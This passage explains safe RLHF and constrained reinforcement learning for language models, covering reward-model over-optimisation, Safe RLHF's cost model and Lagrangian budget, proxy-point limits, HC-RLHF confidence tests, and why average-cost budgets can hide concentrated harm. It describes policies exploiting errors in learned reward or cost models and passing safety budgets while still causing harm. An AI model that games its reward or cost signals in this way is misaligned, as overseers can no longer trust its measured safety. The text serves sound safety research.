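In general, if ĉ is the learned cost and c the true one,

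J_c(π) = J_ĉ(π) + E[total of c − ĉ under π].

The budget limits only the first term on the right. Every guarantee described so far, including those that hold with probability one, applies to the measured cost. If the measurement misses a harm, an agent can stay within the budget and still cause that harm.

The best evidence that training exploits such errors comes from learned rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained a second model on its labels. Optimising a policy against the second model eventually lowered the policy's score under the first. This over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

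Developers usually try to limit over-optimisation with a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained language model and the original. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), this penalty alone is not enough, because the learned reward still has to score responses unlike those in its training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises testing the final system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests instead of relying on its reward score. The same advice applies to a low score from a learned cost.

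### Safe RLHF

Training language models relies heavily on learned signals because no simulator can detect whether a paragraph is harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is the language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). People compare responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

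A single comparison between two responses combines judgements of helpfulness and harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so a worker choosing the better response must decide how to weigh the two. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two judgements and applied a Lagrangian method to them. They describe their work as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

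1. The current model writes between three and six different responses to each prompt. Workers label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness comparisons. It predicts that people will prefer response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))), so a lead of 1 point means about 73 per cent and a lead of 2 points about 88 per cent.
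3. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness comparisons in the same way, with higher scores for more harmful responses. It also learns from the safety labels to give harmful responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.
4. The language model trains with PPO and an adjustable multiplier, as in PPO-Lagrangian, to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost below a limit.

The safety labels in step 3 make a budget possible by fixing zero as the boundary between safe and harmful. Comparisons alone determine only the differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost would leave all the predictions unchanged, and a limit of zero would be meaningless.

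Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and ran three rounds of training. From the second round onwards, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses, and added these to the training data. The share of responses that workers judged harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent on the team's own evaluation set.

The model also became more helpful. Dai and colleagues calculated Elo scores from pairwise comparisons of the models. In human evaluations, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means evaluators would prefer it about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the models, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

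The human labels are stronger evidence than scores from a cost model. *BeaverTails* (2023), a related paper about the dataset, shows that costs fell after training, but it measured those costs with a cost model. In *Safe RLHF*, the cost model for the first round classified 95.6 per cent of its test responses correctly as safe or harmful. Accuracy was only 84.5 and 85.9 per cent for the models in the next two rounds, perhaps because the new prompts were harder.

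An accuracy of 86 per cent is not much help when harm is rare, because most of the responses the cost model flags will be safe. Suppose that 2.45 per cent of responses are harmful and that the model is equally accurate on safe and harmful ones. Among 1,000 responses, it would flag 21 harmful ones, miss 3 or 4, and flag about 138 safe ones. The human labels also have limits, since workers disagree with each other and may overlook harms outside the 14 categories.

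Dai and colleagues also tested whether separating helpfulness from safety was useful. Agreement between workers was 69.00 per cent for helpfulness and 66.53 per cent for safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less. The separation here begins with the human judgements, before any critic or policy update, and preserves information that an overall preference discards. It can therefore change what the agent learns even if every later calculation is exact.

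Safe RLHF also compared its adjustable multiplier with a combined reward, R − w·C, for seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Low weights made the models more helpful but less harmless, and high weights did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged those models worse than the one trained with the adjustable multiplier.

This tests fixed weights more fairly than the early robot experiments did, because the weights in the middle of the range are close together. The result also differs from Spoor and colleagues' finding that adjustable multipliers mostly ended up near the trade-off curve for fixed ones. Dai and colleagues attribute the advantage to a multiplier that falls once the model is safe, so that training does not keep reducing cost at the expense of helpfulness. But the experiment used one small language model, with another language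 model as the judge.

### Stopping before a reward becomes misleading

Limits can also help when the learned signal is a reward. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied rewards made of several parts, each measuring a different quality of the text. Each part is useful up to a level called its proxy point, beyond which a higher score means worse text. The method is designed to bring every part up to its proxy point and no further.

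They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a reference reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of several other measures of text quality as the true standard. When they trained the model on either reward alone, this average first rose and then fell.

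The proxy points also depended on each other because the two rewards are correlated. The best pair of levels differed from the pair found by testing each reward separately. A designer who tests each part of a reward separately may therefore set the wrong limits.

Moskovitz and colleagues tried several ways of using these points as limits.

| Method | What the model maximises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
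| All-PPO | The weighted sum of the rewards | Each reward at most its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Similarity to the original model | Each reward at least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Similarity to the original model | Each reward exactly at its proxy point |

In μ-PPO, the multiplier for a reward can fall to zero once the reward reaches its proxy point, but the reward may still rise if improving another reward happens to raise it. ξ-PPO prevents this because its multipliers can become negative, which penalizes reward beyond the proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues report that keeping each reward within its useful range improved the evaluation scores.

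The method needs access to the true standard to find the proxy points. The first version uses several training runs to find them, while a later version needs only one. In practice the true standard would be human judgement, so the designer would still have to pay people to assess new responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and uses it as a baseline.

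A cost budget offers similar but partial protection. Once the measured cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls, and training puts less pressure on the agent to find responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. But training still favors high-reward responses whose harm the cost model underestimates, as in the loading-bay example. Capping the reward as well would weaken that incentive, though it would not correct the cost model.

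### Later methods for language models

Safe RLHF estimates its average cost from a limited number of responses, so the true average may be above the limit even if the cost model is right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, a method in which the trained model must pass a safety test based on an upper confidence bound for its cost.

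For example, suppose 1,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 2. The 95 per cent upper bound is about −0.1 + 1.645 × 2/√1000 = 0.004, which is just above a limit of zero, so the model fails. With 4,000 responses and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is about −0.05 and the model passes.

The paper reports that HC-RLHF produced safe models with high probability when applied to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The test accounts for chance variation in the sample, but it does not detect a harm that the cost model consistently misses, because testing more responses would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

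Other methods change how the language model is trained or used. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which replaces the reinforcement learning stage with supervised learning on the preference data. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text, and claims to balance helpfulness and safety better than existing methods.

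Large developers have trained for safety without necessarily using a cost budget. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI, for GPT-4, and Anthropic both included adversarial safety prompts in RLHF. This changes the training examples but does not require a separate limit on harm. They also cite Meta's Llama 2 as a case where developers have to adjust the weights between rewards and costs by hand. Experiments with Safe RLHF, constrained RLHF and HC-RLHF all used small models, so they do not show how well cost budgets work for the largest systems.

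### An average over prompts

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they instead limited the average cost over prompts and responses. A language model can meet this limit and still give very high-cost responses to a few kinds of prompt, just as a robot can meet a limit on average cost despite one episode with a very high cost.

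In *Safe RLHF*, 2.45 per cent of the final model's responses were harmful, which is consistent with very different patterns of harm. If the prompts were spread evenly over the 14 categories, the model could have responded harmfully to 2.45 per cent of the prompts in each category, or to 34 per cent of those in one category and none in the others.

Negative costs make the average even less informative, because very safe responses to ordinary questions can offset dangerous responses to other questions. Ninety responses with a cost of −1 and ten with a cost of 9 average zero, so they meet a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful. With an indicator cost, the same responses would average 0.1 and exceed the limit.

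The average also depends on which prompts the developer includes. If a model always gives harmful answers to one kind of question, and such questions make up 1 per cent of the training prompts, those answers add only 1 percentage point to the overall rate of harm. A user who wants those answers can ask only that kind of question and get a harmful answer every time.

A developer could set a separate budget for each category of prompt, so that good performance in one category would not offset harm in another. The developer would need to know the categories in advance and have enough examples of each. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes another 2026 method, RAD, which replaces the limit on average cost with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. This makes it harder for many safe responses to offset a few very harmful ones, provided that the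 cost model assigns the harmful ones high costs.
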